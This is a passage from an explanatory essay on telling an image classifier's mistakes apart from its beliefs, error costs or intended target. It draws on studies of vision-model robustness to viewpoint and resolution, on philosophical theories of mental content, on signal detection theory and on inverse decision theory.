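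Resampling an answer is also different from improving the evidence, because all thirty answers to a question rest on the same information. A classifier that rightly doubts that a grey blur is a cat will answer "no" all thirty times. If the blur is a cat, the error is all bias, but a sharper picture might correct it immediately. Bias under resampling therefore doesn't show that an error would remain with better evidence.

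To show that, researchers have to change the evidence. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) did this with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. It tested five leading models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. All five models answered every question about the unaltered originals correctly. When asked to count in the altered pictures, they were right only 17.05% of the time, and 75.7% of their answers were the usual number, which was the answer the researchers had predicted.

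Each picture came in three sizes, with a longest side of 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels. The size made only a marginal difference to accuracy. On the obvious reading, the models had a strong prior belief that chickens have two legs, and clearer pictures of the third leg did very little to shift it. This is Sobel and Copp's Fred, who stays sure that it won't rain whatever the clouds look like. (A determined sceptic could say that the models were aiming at the usual number of legs for that kind of animal. The better-evidence test can't exclude this, since the same answers would follow.)

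### New angles

The commenter also suggested changing the angle. In an early test of this, *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Recognition models' performance fell by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), argued that the comparison was flawed because the researchers had run the models on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the individual objects. Either way, we can't tell from an average drop whether a classifier that misses an object from one side will miss it from the other.

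Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, came closer to the tester's situation by showing classifiers many views of the same object. They rendered 30 detailed 3D models, including a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the views were common in ImageNet. When the researchers chose the position and rotation at random, it correctly labelled only 3.09% of the pictures of the median object. Some of these poses put the object so far away that a person would probably struggle to recognise it too.

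This is worse for the tester than correlated errors. A classifier that misses 97% of random views of its own target answers "no" to them slightly more often than our dog classifier answers "no" to cats, which it does 95% of the time. Because mistakes are now common, a "no" carries almost no information.

How consistent these errors look depends on what the tester records. Inception-v3 gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with high confidence. If the tester records the label given to each picture of a school bus, almost every mistake is different, and the errors are mostly variance. If the tester records only whether the classifier said "school bus", the answer is repeatedly "no", and the same errors are mostly bias.

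Changing the object or the classifier didn't help much. In one set of poses, 83% led to errors for all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, AlexNet also got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. Both were trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3. Much of this overlap may be because all three classifiers rarely got a random pose right.

Errors on nearby views are especially unlikely to be independent. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), a person moved objects back and forth in front of a robot's camera while a classifier labelled each frame. The classifier's errors clustered in the frames where the object was far away. A tester would get hardly any more evidence from two neighbouring frames in that part of the video than from one.

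*Objaverse* (2022) reports a comparison that bears more directly on whether errors are correlated. The researchers rendered each object from 12 random orientations, then compared the share of pictures a model classified correctly with the share of objects it classified correctly at least once. If a model classifies 30% of pictures correctly and its errors are independent, it should recognise 98.6% of objects at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.7¹²). A lower figure would mean that it misses some objects from most angles. The researchers themselves used the gap between the two accuracies to show how badly models handle unusual orientations.

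*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined nine vision models using 8,200 household objects, each rendered from 72 angles five degrees apart. It called a view unstable if a small camera movement greatly changed a model's numerical representation of the picture. Some unstable views were "accidental", meaning that the angle hid the object's shape, as when the camera looks at a painting edge-on. Others were merely unusual in the training data. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, had the correct label among its top five for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental views.

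These figures combine different objects, so they don't give the probability of a repeat, but they suggest that a new angle will help if the old one was accidental. The models agreed moderately about which views were accidental (an overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly at all about which were unusual (0.12). A tester could therefore show a doubtful view to several models. If most of them fail, the view may hide the subject, while a failure by only one suggests a cause in that model's training.

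Newer systems still have this difficulty, at least on some tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found that most vision-language models were substantially worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the pictures came from different viewpoints.

### Why a sharper picture can be harder

Blackwell's guarantee doesn't extend to a trained classifier, because the classifier has only learned to use pictures like those in its training set, and a sharp picture may be unlike them.

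Early work on resolution showed how this happens. A common training program cuts a random piece out of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizes it to a standard number of pixels. At test time, it usually trims only the edges. As *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) explains, objects therefore look smaller on average in testing than in training. Raising the test resolution a little helps correct this, but raising it further makes objects larger than the ones the classifier learned from. Whiskers that were two pixels wide in training might now be six pixels wide, and the patterns that used to raise the score for "cat" no longer match.

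In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), the accuracy of one version of ResNet-50 rose from 52.8% at the lowest test resolution to 77.1% at an intermediate one, then fell to 71.7% at the highest.

Extra resolution mainly helps current models when the original picture was very poor. *LR0.FM* (2025) compared vision-language models on 15 image datasets and found that accuracy began to fall only at 64 by 64 pixels, and fell much more steeply below 32 by 32. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% from full resolution down to 40%, then dropped to 56.5% at 20% resolution and 33.4% at 10%.

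A steady average can hide many changed answers, though. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested ten vision-language models with at most 12 billion parameters on 1,000 picture-question pairs. They enlarged the pictures by up to six times or surrounded them with white space, neither of which added information about the subject. They recorded how often wrong answers became right and right answers became wrong.

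This is the closest available measurement of the quantity the tester needs. The table shows averages over the different changes, for four of the models.

| Model | Wrong on the original picture | Wrong on a changed picture after being wrong | Wrong on a changed picture after being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40% | 63% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37% | 59% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65% | 67% | 33% |
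| Llama-3.2-11B | 50% | 52% | 33% |

If the errors were independent, the last two columns would be equal. They differ by 19 to 50 percentage points, so an error on one version of a picture makes an error on another much more likely. Across all ten models and every kind of change, the repeat probability ranged from 0.51 to 0.71. If our imaginary cat classifier repeated its errors at those rates, a second "no" would multiply the odds by 1.3 to 1.9.

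I wouldn't apply these numbers to a particular classifier. The models were wrong far more than 10% of the time, some questions can be answered correctly by luck, and Schild and de Melo warn that their measures are suitable only for comparing models on the same sample. New pictures with more detail might also correct more errors than enlargements do.

The last column is evidence that enlarging a picture can create errors. Enlargement alone turned about 32% of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers into wrong ones. This happens partly because these models divide a picture into small squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and process each square as a unit called a token. Enlarging the picture moves the boundaries, so an ear that fitted in one square may now be spread across four. If there are too many tokens, some models shrink the picture again and lose the detail the tester wanted to add.

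Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, compared pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel in height or width. In some pairs, this difference changed how the model divided up the picture. Answers switched between right and wrong more often in those pairs than in the other pairs, by an average of 5.59 percentage points across seven models and four tasks.

They then examined 300 errors caused by such changes, without altering the model's visual input. In 59.3% of cases, the model could read out the correct information when told what to read. In those cases the model had the evidence, but the original question hadn't led it to use it. It's hard to say what such a model "believed", because the belief that best fits its first answer is false, while its answer to a reworded question reveals a true one.

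### Designing a better test

If the tester wants to know whether a classifier is looking for cats in general, pictures of different cats are better than more pictures of one cat. In the running example, the correlation between a cat classifier's errors on two pictures of the same cat is 0.78. With a correlation of *r*, *n* pictures give as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones for estimating how often it outputs "no" for cats. Ten pictures of one cat therefore give as much information as 1.25 independent pictures. Pictures of ten different cats could give as much as ten, and each "no" would again multiply the odds by 9.5. But the tester should also vary the angle, because Alcorn and colleagues' results for vehicles suggest that an unfamiliar pose can cause errors on many similar objects.

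If the doubt is about one particular cat, the second picture should remove a possible cause of the mistake, such as the lighting, distance or background. When Vo and colleagues masked the backgrounds of their altered pictures, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. The tester should also resize a sharp photograph to the classifier's usual input dimensions, if known, so that the cat appears at a familiar size. Repeating the same question won't help with a systematic mistake. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change.

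The tester also needs to estimate how often errors repeat, using cases where the target isn't in doubt. One option is to train a similar classifier on carefully checked pictures of cats and confirm that it recognises most of them. The tester then shows it many views of each of several hundred new cats and, for every miss, counts how often it also misses another view of the same cat. Counting separately for changes in angle, lighting and resolution shows which kind of second picture is most likely to correct an error. Schild and de Melo recommend at least 75 initially wrong answers for their measure, so if the classifier misses 10% of cats, the tester would need about 750 cats.

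The tester can also test the original classifier on subjects about which the competing hypotheses agree. A garden chair is neither a cat nor a dog, so a "yes" to it is a mistake under either hypothesis, and the tester can check whether the mistake recurs when the chair is seen from other angles. This measures the correlation between false "yes" answers, which may differ from the correlation between misses.

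Both estimates are averages, and the disputed cat may not be typical. Suppose that for one cat in ten, the similar classifier misses the cat from 90% of angles, and for each of the others, from about 1%. Its overall miss rate is about 10% and its repeat probability is about 0.8, but hardly any individual cat matches those figures. If the frequently missed cats are all hairless and the disputed cat is too, the tester should use a miss probability of 0.9 for both pictures. Each "no" then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so even the original answer was very weak evidence for a dog classifier.

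## Mistake or broader target: the disjunction problem

A classifier that answers "no" to hairless cats from every angle may not be making a mistake. If its target is cats with fur, each "no" is correct. The same difficulty arises with "yes" answers. A classifier trained on pictures of cats that also answers "yes" to foxes at dusk has made no error if its target is "cat, or fox at dusk".

Philosophers of mind met this problem in the 1980s, when several were trying to explain how a thought can be about one thing and not another. Scott (2002), in *The Psychological Implausibility of Naturalized Content*, gives a typical example. A person sees a cat on a dark night, and it triggers a mental state, written DOG, that dogs normally trigger. The person has mistaken a cat for a dog if DOG means "dog", but is right if it means "dog or cat on a dark night".

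### A theory with no room for error

These philosophers started from causes because resemblance didn't seem enough. Dennis Stampe (1977) considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It resembles both equally, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Perhaps a thought is likewise about dogs because dogs cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, such theories usually aim to explain meaning without relying on meaning, intention or anything similar. This puts the philosopher in much the same position as the tester, who has inputs and outputs but can't ask what anyone meant the classifier to do.

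In the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper has caused the mental state CAT, so on this theory CAT represents crumpled paper as well as cats, and the person hasn't made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, because whatever caused the state is included in its meaning. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the meaning becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

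On the simple theory, every "yes" from our classifier is correct, because getting a "yes" is what makes something part of the target. Missed cats don't count as errors either, for a similar reason. Cummins (1989) points out in *Meaning and Mental Representation* that if only some cats trigger a state, the theory gives no reason to say that the state represents cats in general and not just the cats that trigger it.

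Counting only reliable causes of a "yes" does not solve the problem, even though foxes get a "yes" much less often than cats do. People can be reliably wrong, as Cummins notes, for instance if someone takes every shrew for a mouse. An unreliable cause also becomes reliable if it is described narrowly enough. Foxes in general may rarely get a "yes", while a fox at dusk, facing away from the camera at twenty metres, gets one almost every time.

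Marius Usher proposed a statistical solution, which Scott (2001) describes in an earlier draft of the same paper. On this proposal, a state represents whatever it shares the most mutual information with, meaning whatever we can learn most about from its occurrence. A DOG state caused by a cat on a dark night then counts as an error, provided that DOG still shares more mutual information with dogs than with anything else.

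But the result depends on which candidates the tester lists. Suppose a tester shows our classifier 400 cats, 100 foxes at dusk and 500 other things, and it answers "yes" to 90% of the cats, 90% of the foxes and 2% of the rest. Its answers share 0.42 bits of information with the property of being a cat and 0.69 bits with the property of being a cat or a fox at dusk, so the disjunction scores higher than "cat" if the tester includes it as a candidate.

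Robert Rupert's theory rules out the broader target by allowing a state to represent only natural kinds, such as chemical substances and species. The state represents the kind whose members trigger it in the highest proportion of encounters. "Fox at dusk" isn't a natural kind, so the target is cats, and responding to foxes is a mistake. But this result depends mostly on the restriction to natural kinds, which would also exclude hot dogs as a target.

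### Good conditions

A more promising idea is that a state means whatever causes it when conditions are good. For example, twelve rings in a stump mean the tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal, but a tree may not grow a ring in a very bad year. For vision, good conditions might include bright light, a short distance and nothing in the way. If foxes get a "yes" at dusk but not in daylight, the classifier's target is cats and its "yes" answers to foxes at dusk are mistakes. If foxes get a "yes" in daylight too, the target is probably broader, perhaps small furry animals with pointed ears.

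The better-evidence test is a version of this theory. The tester shows the same animal again in a sharper picture, uses the classifier's answer in these good conditions to decide what its target is, and then judges the earlier answer by that target. So objections to the theory also apply to the test.

Fodor raised two of these objections in 1984. First, if only cats get a "yes" in good light, the target could be "cat", but it could equally be "cat in good light". Second, the target may change with the light. A classifier could have the target "cat" by day and "cat or fox" at dusk, so a defender of the theory must explain why the daylight answers should set the standard for the others.

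The hardest part for a tester is saying which conditions are good. Daylight is better than dusk for telling whether an animal is a cat. But if the classifier's target is the glow of an animal's eyes in torchlight, night is better, because daylight removes the glow. A tester who calls daylight "good" has therefore already assumed something about the target. The tester also can't define good conditions as those in which the classifier makes the fewest mistakes, because counting mistakes requires knowing the target.

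Cummins argues that this circle is very hard to escape. Whether a cat triggers CAT in a person depends on the light, but also on whether the person is paying attention and draws the right conclusions from what they know about cats. Describing those conditions already involves talking about what the person's states represent.

As a shortcut, he considers defining good conditions as conditions like those on one occasion when a cat did trigger CAT. This avoids any mention of meaning, but it gives no principled way to generalise from the example. A tester who uses one correctly classified photograph as the standard would have the same problem, with no principled way to decide whether the next picture should match its brightness, its resolution or the position of the cat's ears.

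Higher resolution is a partial exception, because a sharper version of a picture is at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, whatever the target is. But some classifiers do worse on sharper pictures. Suppose a classifier outputs "no" for a picture of a fox at its training resolution and "yes" at a higher one. The "yes" reveals the target if good conditions are those that suit an ideal observer, but it is a mistake if they are those that suit this classifier.

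### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), placed the good conditions in the learning period. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that DOG occurs only in response to real dogs, in good light and without distractions. By the end of this period DOG means "dog", so if a fox triggers it later, the learner has made a mistake.

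This seems to suit classifiers well, because they have a training period with labelled pictures. If the pictures labelled "cat" all showed cats, then the target is cats, and a "yes" to a fox after training is an error. One of Fodor's objections also doesn't apply to classifiers. He argued that learning has no principled end point, because people keep correcting their use of words, but a classifier's training ends when its parameters stop changing.

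His other objection is harder to answer. If the fox had turned up just before the end of the learning period instead of just after it, it would have triggered DOG then too. So the learner seems to have acquired a response to both dogs and foxes, which went unnoticed because no fox appeared during the lessons. We can't explain the meaning of DOG by saying that the teacher wanted the learner to pick out dogs, because intentions are among the things the theory was meant to explain.

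Classifier training allows a better reply. If a picture of a fox labelled "not cat" had appeared during training, it would have pushed the score for such pictures down. The "yes" is an error by that standard. A theory based only on which inputs trigger which responses has no such standard. But the standard depends on the label. An annotator looking at the same dark picture might have taken the fox for a cat, and training would then have reinforced the "yes", making the annotator's mistake part of the standard.

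Cummins adds that, under Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if the probability of a dog, given the state, is 1. Learners seem able to recognise dogs without being that reliable. A classifier that still answered "yes" to a few foxes at the end of its training wouldn't meet this condition, so the theory would give it no determinate target of the kind we wanted.

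The makers' intentions can explain what a classifier is for. Its target could be cats simply because they wanted a cat detector, just as "%" means per cent because people use it that way. But the makers may not have got what they wanted, as Carter and colleagues' networks showed, and a behavioural test uses neither the makers' wishes nor the training record.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he introduced in *Psychosemantics* (1987), doesn't rely on good conditions or learning periods. Foxes trigger DOG only because dogs do and people mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs didn't trigger DOG, foxes wouldn't either, but if someone learned to tell the two apart, only dogs would trigger it. On Fodor's theory, DOG means "dog" because of this one-way dependence. If it meant "dog or fox", neither animal's effect would depend on the other's.

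More exactly, the theory has three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. Anything else that causes DOG does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the present time, not just in the history of how the links formed.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs, where the bell came to cause salivation only because food did, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* presents the theory as an attempt at a sufficient condition for meaning, so a state could fail the test and still mean something for another reason.

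Cummins's objection uses mice and shrews. Both trigger MOUSE by way of the same mousey look, which leaves three places to break the chain.

| Link that fails | Do mice still trigger MOUSE? | Do shrews still trigger MOUSE? |
|---|---|---|
| From the mousey look to MOUSE | no | no |
| From mice to the mousey look | no | yes |
| From shrews to the mousey look | yes | no |

Fodor needs shrews to stop triggering MOUSE when mice stop triggering it, which happens only if a mousey look no longer triggers MOUSE. He also needs mice to keep triggering MOUSE when shrews stop, which happens only if shrews no longer look mousey. So he has to imagine a different breakdown for each half of his claim. Cummins admits that Fodor could build this into the definition, but doubts that the result would still explain why MOUSE means "mouse".

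In the table, the mousey look also seems more basic than either animal. Both animals trigger MOUSE only because of that look, and the look would still trigger MOUSE if mice or shrews changed their appearance. MOUSE might then mean "mousey look" by Fodor's own conditions. Real animals can trigger the state through many looks, sounds and smells, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories argues that this only changes the difficulty. There may then be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory gives the state no meaning.

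Someone could try Fodor's idea on a classifier by retraining two copies of it, one to answer "no" to foxes and the other to answer "no" to cats. If the first copy still accepts cats but the second now also rejects foxes, the original "yes" to foxes looks like a mistake. But the outcome could depend on how the retraining works. Changing whatever detects pointed ears might change the answers for both animals, while learning a difference in colour might change the answer for only one. Retraining also goes beyond a behavioural test, since it changes the parameters.

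Background textures are an even harder case for Fodor's theory. A texture may have gained its influence during training because it appeared with cats, as Pavlov's bell accompanied food. But if the texture would still produce "yes" after the program stopped responding to cats, its effect doesn't now depend on the program's response to cats. The second condition then fails, and the theory no longer implies that the classifier's target is cats.

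### Functions and the frog

A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank. If someone fills the tank with water, the gauge still has that function, so its reading is wrong. Dretske and Ruth Millikan both hoped to explain mistaken thoughts in this way. Natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood, and perhaps it or a similar process gives mental states the function of representing particular things.

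Dretske (1986) applied the idea to marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets and are poisoned by oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets line the bacteria up with a magnetic field that slopes downwards, so they swim away from the oxygen-rich surface. Southern bacteria have the opposite polarity, and one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where that water is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the field, they have misrepresented nothing, even though the bacterium died.

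Frogs raise a similar problem, because they snap at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Fodor argued that if all such things in a frog's pond were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would be equally good for the frog, so natural selection couldn't make one of them the function. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and also thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This settles the case of hearts but not of frogs, because frogs got their food by detecting small dark moving things, and both the detecting and the eating helped them survive.

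Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which here is the frog's prey-catching system. That system helped frogs to survive only when there was something nutritious where the frog snapped, so on her theory the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes and visual pathways can't respond to nutritional value, so they can't have been selected for doing so, and she concludes that the content is something like "small, dark, moving". A frog that snaps at a black plastic pellet is therefore mistaken according to Millikan and correct according to Neander. A frog with damage to its thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand, and both theories would count that as a mistake.

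The two approaches disagree in the same way about the cat flap from the first section, if the owners' choices stand in for natural selection. The flap uses the classifier's answers, and the owners keep it because it lets their cat in. On Millikan's approach, the target is cats, so a "yes" to a fox at dusk is a mistake. On Neander's, the target is something with the visible features the classifier responds to, so a "yes" to a fox that has those features at dusk is correct. An error would require something like a corrupted file.

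Testing the flap's behaviour wouldn't settle the matter, as an imaginary case from Paul Pietroski (1992) suggests. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory their new state means "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. But Millikan can predict the same behaviour and call it a fatal mistake.

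Cummins raises the different objection that function depends on history. A physical duplicate of an animal would have no evolutionary past, so on Millikan's theory its states would represent nothing, although it would behave exactly like the original. Two classifiers with identical parameters raise the same difficulty. If one was trained on cats and the other on cats and foxes at dusk, their functions may differ, and so may the answers that count as mistakes, but a tester would see the same outputs from both.

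Behaviour is still useful evidence about function. Cummins notes that biologists rarely know the evolutionary history of a mechanism before they study what it does. They see bees watch a dance, fly off in the direction it indicates and find flowers, and only then work out why the dance evolved.

### When both answers are right

A classifier's target can also be an appearance, such as "looks like a cat from here". A cat curled up with its back to the camera looks like a cushion, so "no" is correct. From the front it looks like a cat, so "yes" is correct. The answer changes with the better view, as in the better-evidence test, but the first answer was not a mistake.

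The table shows this for a cat and a fox, each photographed first in a poor view and then in a good one.

| Possible target | Cat: "no" from behind, "yes" from the front | Fox: "yes" at dusk, "no" in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | mistake, then correct | mistake, then correct |
| Looks like a cat from here | both correct | both correct |
| Cat facing the camera, or fox at dusk | both correct | both correct |

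The earlier calculation compared only cat and dog classifiers, so it left out an appearance classifier, whose target is anything that looks like a cat. Suppose that 90% of pictures of cats look like cats, independently from one picture to the next, and that the appearance classifier never errs about its target. It answers "no" to the first of two cat pictures and "yes" to the second with probability 0.09, the same as our cat classifier. These two answers therefore don't favour either classifier over the other, however strongly they count against a dog classifier.

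Appearance targets are hard to exclude because they never force a classifier to make an error. If a cat and a fox produce the same picture, the classifier gives both the same answer. It must then be wrong about one of them if its target is cats, but it can be right about both if its target depends only on the picture. At the extreme, the target could be "pictures to which this program answers 'yes'", which makes error impossible.

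That extreme target predicts nothing, so the tester has to run the classifier on each new picture to find out how it will answer. "Cats, with mistakes about foxes at dusk" is more useful because it predicts a "no" for a fox at noon, but "cat, or fox at dusk" makes the same prediction. Usefulness therefore counts against a target made to fit every answer, but it doesn't always favour a description that includes mistakes.

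The tester can also separate a thing's general look from other evidence about what it is. A cat-shaped doorstop with a visible price tag has the outline of a cat, but the tag shows it isn't one. If the classifier outputs "no", that is evidence against a target as simple as the outline. A "yes" would fit a classifier that targets appearance, but also one that targets cats and hasn't learned what price tags mean.

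Dretske thought that some creatures escape this problem because they have several routes to the same state. In Scott's example, a person can recognise a hamburger by sight, smell, taste or touch. These routes have the hamburger in common, but no single appearance. Someone could still say that the state means "looks, smells, tastes or feels like a hamburger". Dretske answered that a creature able to learn new signs has no fixed list of appearances for its state to mean. Barry Loewer (1987) objected that the list becomes fixed when the creature dies, since it can't learn anything more.

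A classifier with fixed parameters can't add to its list of signs of a cat after training ends. Dretske's argument would apply better to a cat flap that also read microchips and kept learning new signs of a cat from its owners' corrections. A classifier that uses only pictures is more like the magnetic bacterium. Dretske concluded that there was no definite answer to whether the bacterium had misrepresented anything, and there may be none to whether the classifier misrepresented the fox.

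## Beliefs and error costs that produce the same decisions

Suppose two classifiers have the same target, cats, and neither counts a fox at dusk as one. Even if they give the same answer to every picture, they can differ in their beliefs and error costs, because a difference in beliefs can cancel a difference in error costs.

### Caution that cancels a false belief

A classifier's belief about whether a picture shows a cat combines its prior, π, which is the probability it gives to a cat before processing the picture, with the evidence in the picture. We can measure that evidence with the likelihood ratio, *L*, which is the probability of such a picture if it shows a cat divided by the probability if it doesn't. If a certain kind of blur appears in 6% of cat pictures and 1% of other pictures, its likelihood ratio is 6.

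Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

*q*(*x*)/(1 − *q*(*x*)) = [π/(1 − π)] · *L*

The classifier says "yes" if *q*(*x*) is at least *c*, which is the same as saying that the odds on the left are at least *c*/(1 − *c*). Substituting and rearranging gives the rule in terms of the evidence:

say "yes" if *L* ≥ [(1 − π)/π] · [*c*/(1 − *c*)]

The first factor is the prior odds against a cat. The second is *k*, how many times worse a false "yes" is than a false "no". Only their product affects the answers.

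A classifier with a prior of 0.2 for "cat" and a threshold of 0.5 requires a likelihood ratio of at least 4 × 1 = 4 to output "yes", because the odds against a cat are 4 to 1 and the two errors are equally bad. A classifier with a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8 requires a ratio of at least 1 × 4 = 4, because the odds are even and a false "yes" is four times as bad as a false "no". The two classifiers therefore agree on every possible input. We can construct any number of others that also agree with them, since every prior strictly between 0 and 1 can be paired with an error cost that makes the product 4.

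| Prior | Cost of a false "yes" relative to a false "no" | Threshold | Belief when *L* = 3 (answer "no") | Belief when *L* = 6 (answer "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

If one picture in five shows a cat, the classifier in the second row has an accurate prior. The one in the third row greatly overestimates how common cats are, but its reluctance to give a false "yes" exactly offsets this. Sharper pictures change the likelihood ratio, but they won't expose the false belief because both classifiers still compare that ratio with 4.

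Something similar happens in practice. A developer trains a cat flap's classifier on equal numbers of cats and other animals, which gives it a prior of about 0.5. In the garden only one visitor in five is a cat, so the developer raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who later saw the 0.8 in the settings might think the developer considered letting in a raccoon worse than shutting out a cat, when the higher cut-off only corrects the prior.

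### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating how well someone can detect something from how willing they are to say that they have. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft. In the theory's simplest form, each picture produces a single number in the observer. For pictures without a cat, the numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pictures with a cat produce the same curve, moved to the right by a distance *d*′. The observer says "yes" when the number exceeds a criterion.

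The distance *d*′ measures sensitivity, and the criterion's position measures response bias. A tester can calculate both from the hit rate (how often cats get a "yes") and the false-alarm rate (how often other things do). Each rate corresponds to a position on the bell curve, and *d*′ is the difference between the two positions.

Suppose *d*′ is 2. An observer who needs a likelihood ratio of 4 will have a hit rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. One who needs a ratio of 1 will have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. The first misses more than twice as many cats, but *d*′ calculated from either pair of rates is 2, so the tester can see that the extra misses come from a stricter criterion and not from poorer eyesight.

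This is real progress on a problem that the better-evidence test left open, since a second look at one cat couldn't distinguish a classifier that is bad at recognising cats from one that is cautious. Over many pictures, a cautious classifier makes up for its misses with fewer false alarms, while an insensitive one doesn't. (The calculation relies on the two bell curves having the same width. If they don't, *d*′ can appear to change when only the criterion has moved.)

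A likelihood-ratio criterion of 4 is the product in the rule above, and the hit and false-alarm rates don't show how much of it comes from the prior and how much from the costs. A response bias may also come from something the experimenter never thought of, such as an unsure volunteer picking the answer the experimenter seems to want.

The experimenter can try to separate beliefs from error costs by changing one of them. If the observers learn that half the pictures now show cats, someone with a previous prior of 0.2 and equal error costs should lower the criterion from 4 to 1, while someone who already had a prior of 0.5 has no reason to change. But this only works if the observers believe what they are told, and a trained classifier with fixed parameters usually can't be given this information. The experimenter can give it to a vision-language model by putting "one picture in five shows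 a cat" in the question, but the model may not use that figure as its prior.

### Inverse decision theory

A tester who already knows the beliefs can infer the costs of errors from the decisions. This is called inverse decision theory, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gave the first statistical analysis of it. The paper's main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can make two kinds of error, and the aim is to learn from the doctor's decisions how bad the doctor considers each one.

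A decision with two options and two states has four possible outcomes, each with its own cost. Laidlaw and Russell first show that these costs affect the decision only through a single number, the probability threshold for choosing one option over the other. Suppose the owners of a cat flap lose 10 if it lets in a raccoon, 4 if it shuts out the cat, 1 if it opens for the cat (some heat escapes) and nothing if it stays shut with no cat outside. Opening for a raccoon is 10 worse than staying shut, and shutting out the cat is 3 worse than opening. The flap should therefore open when the probability that the cat is outside exceeds 10/(10 + 3), or about 0.77. Any other set of costs with the same ratio of 10 to 3 leads to the same decisions, so an observer can't work out the four separate costs from the decisions.

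The paper's next lemma is the rule we have been using, that the best decision is "yes" if *q*(*x*) ≥ *c*. To estimate the threshold *c*, the tester calculates *q*(*x*) for every observed case, sorts the cases by it, and looks for where the decisions switch from "no" to "yes". If the doctor leaves a patient with a 22% chance of a heart attack untreated and treats one with a 26% chance, the threshold lies between those figures.

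The number of decisions this takes depends on how many cases fall near the switch. Let *p_c* be roughly the density of cases with beliefs around *c*. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is at least

ln(2/δ)/(*p_c* · ε)

The estimate can be more than ε too high only if no observed case has a belief between *c* and *c* + ε, because a "yes" to such a case would have ruled out the higher estimate. Each case has a probability of at least *p_c* · ε of falling in that range, so the chance that none of them does shrinks exponentially with the number of cases. The same argument applies just below *c*. Allowing each of these two failures a probability of δ/2 gives the formula.

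For example, if the beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *p_c* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the tester needs 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

When every case is clear, all the beliefs are 0 or 1, so *p_c* is zero near the threshold and every threshold between 0 and 1 produces the same decisions. The method then fails completely. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, in this situation, for any estimation method there is some error cost that it will get substantially wrong at least half the time, however many decisions it uses. They give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so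 the decision doesn't show how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result would show much more.

### Deciders who don't make the best choice

People and classifiers don't always make the best use of the evidence. A doctor in a hurry may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and a classifier may ignore colour. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that the decider picks the rule with the lowest expected loss from a limited set.

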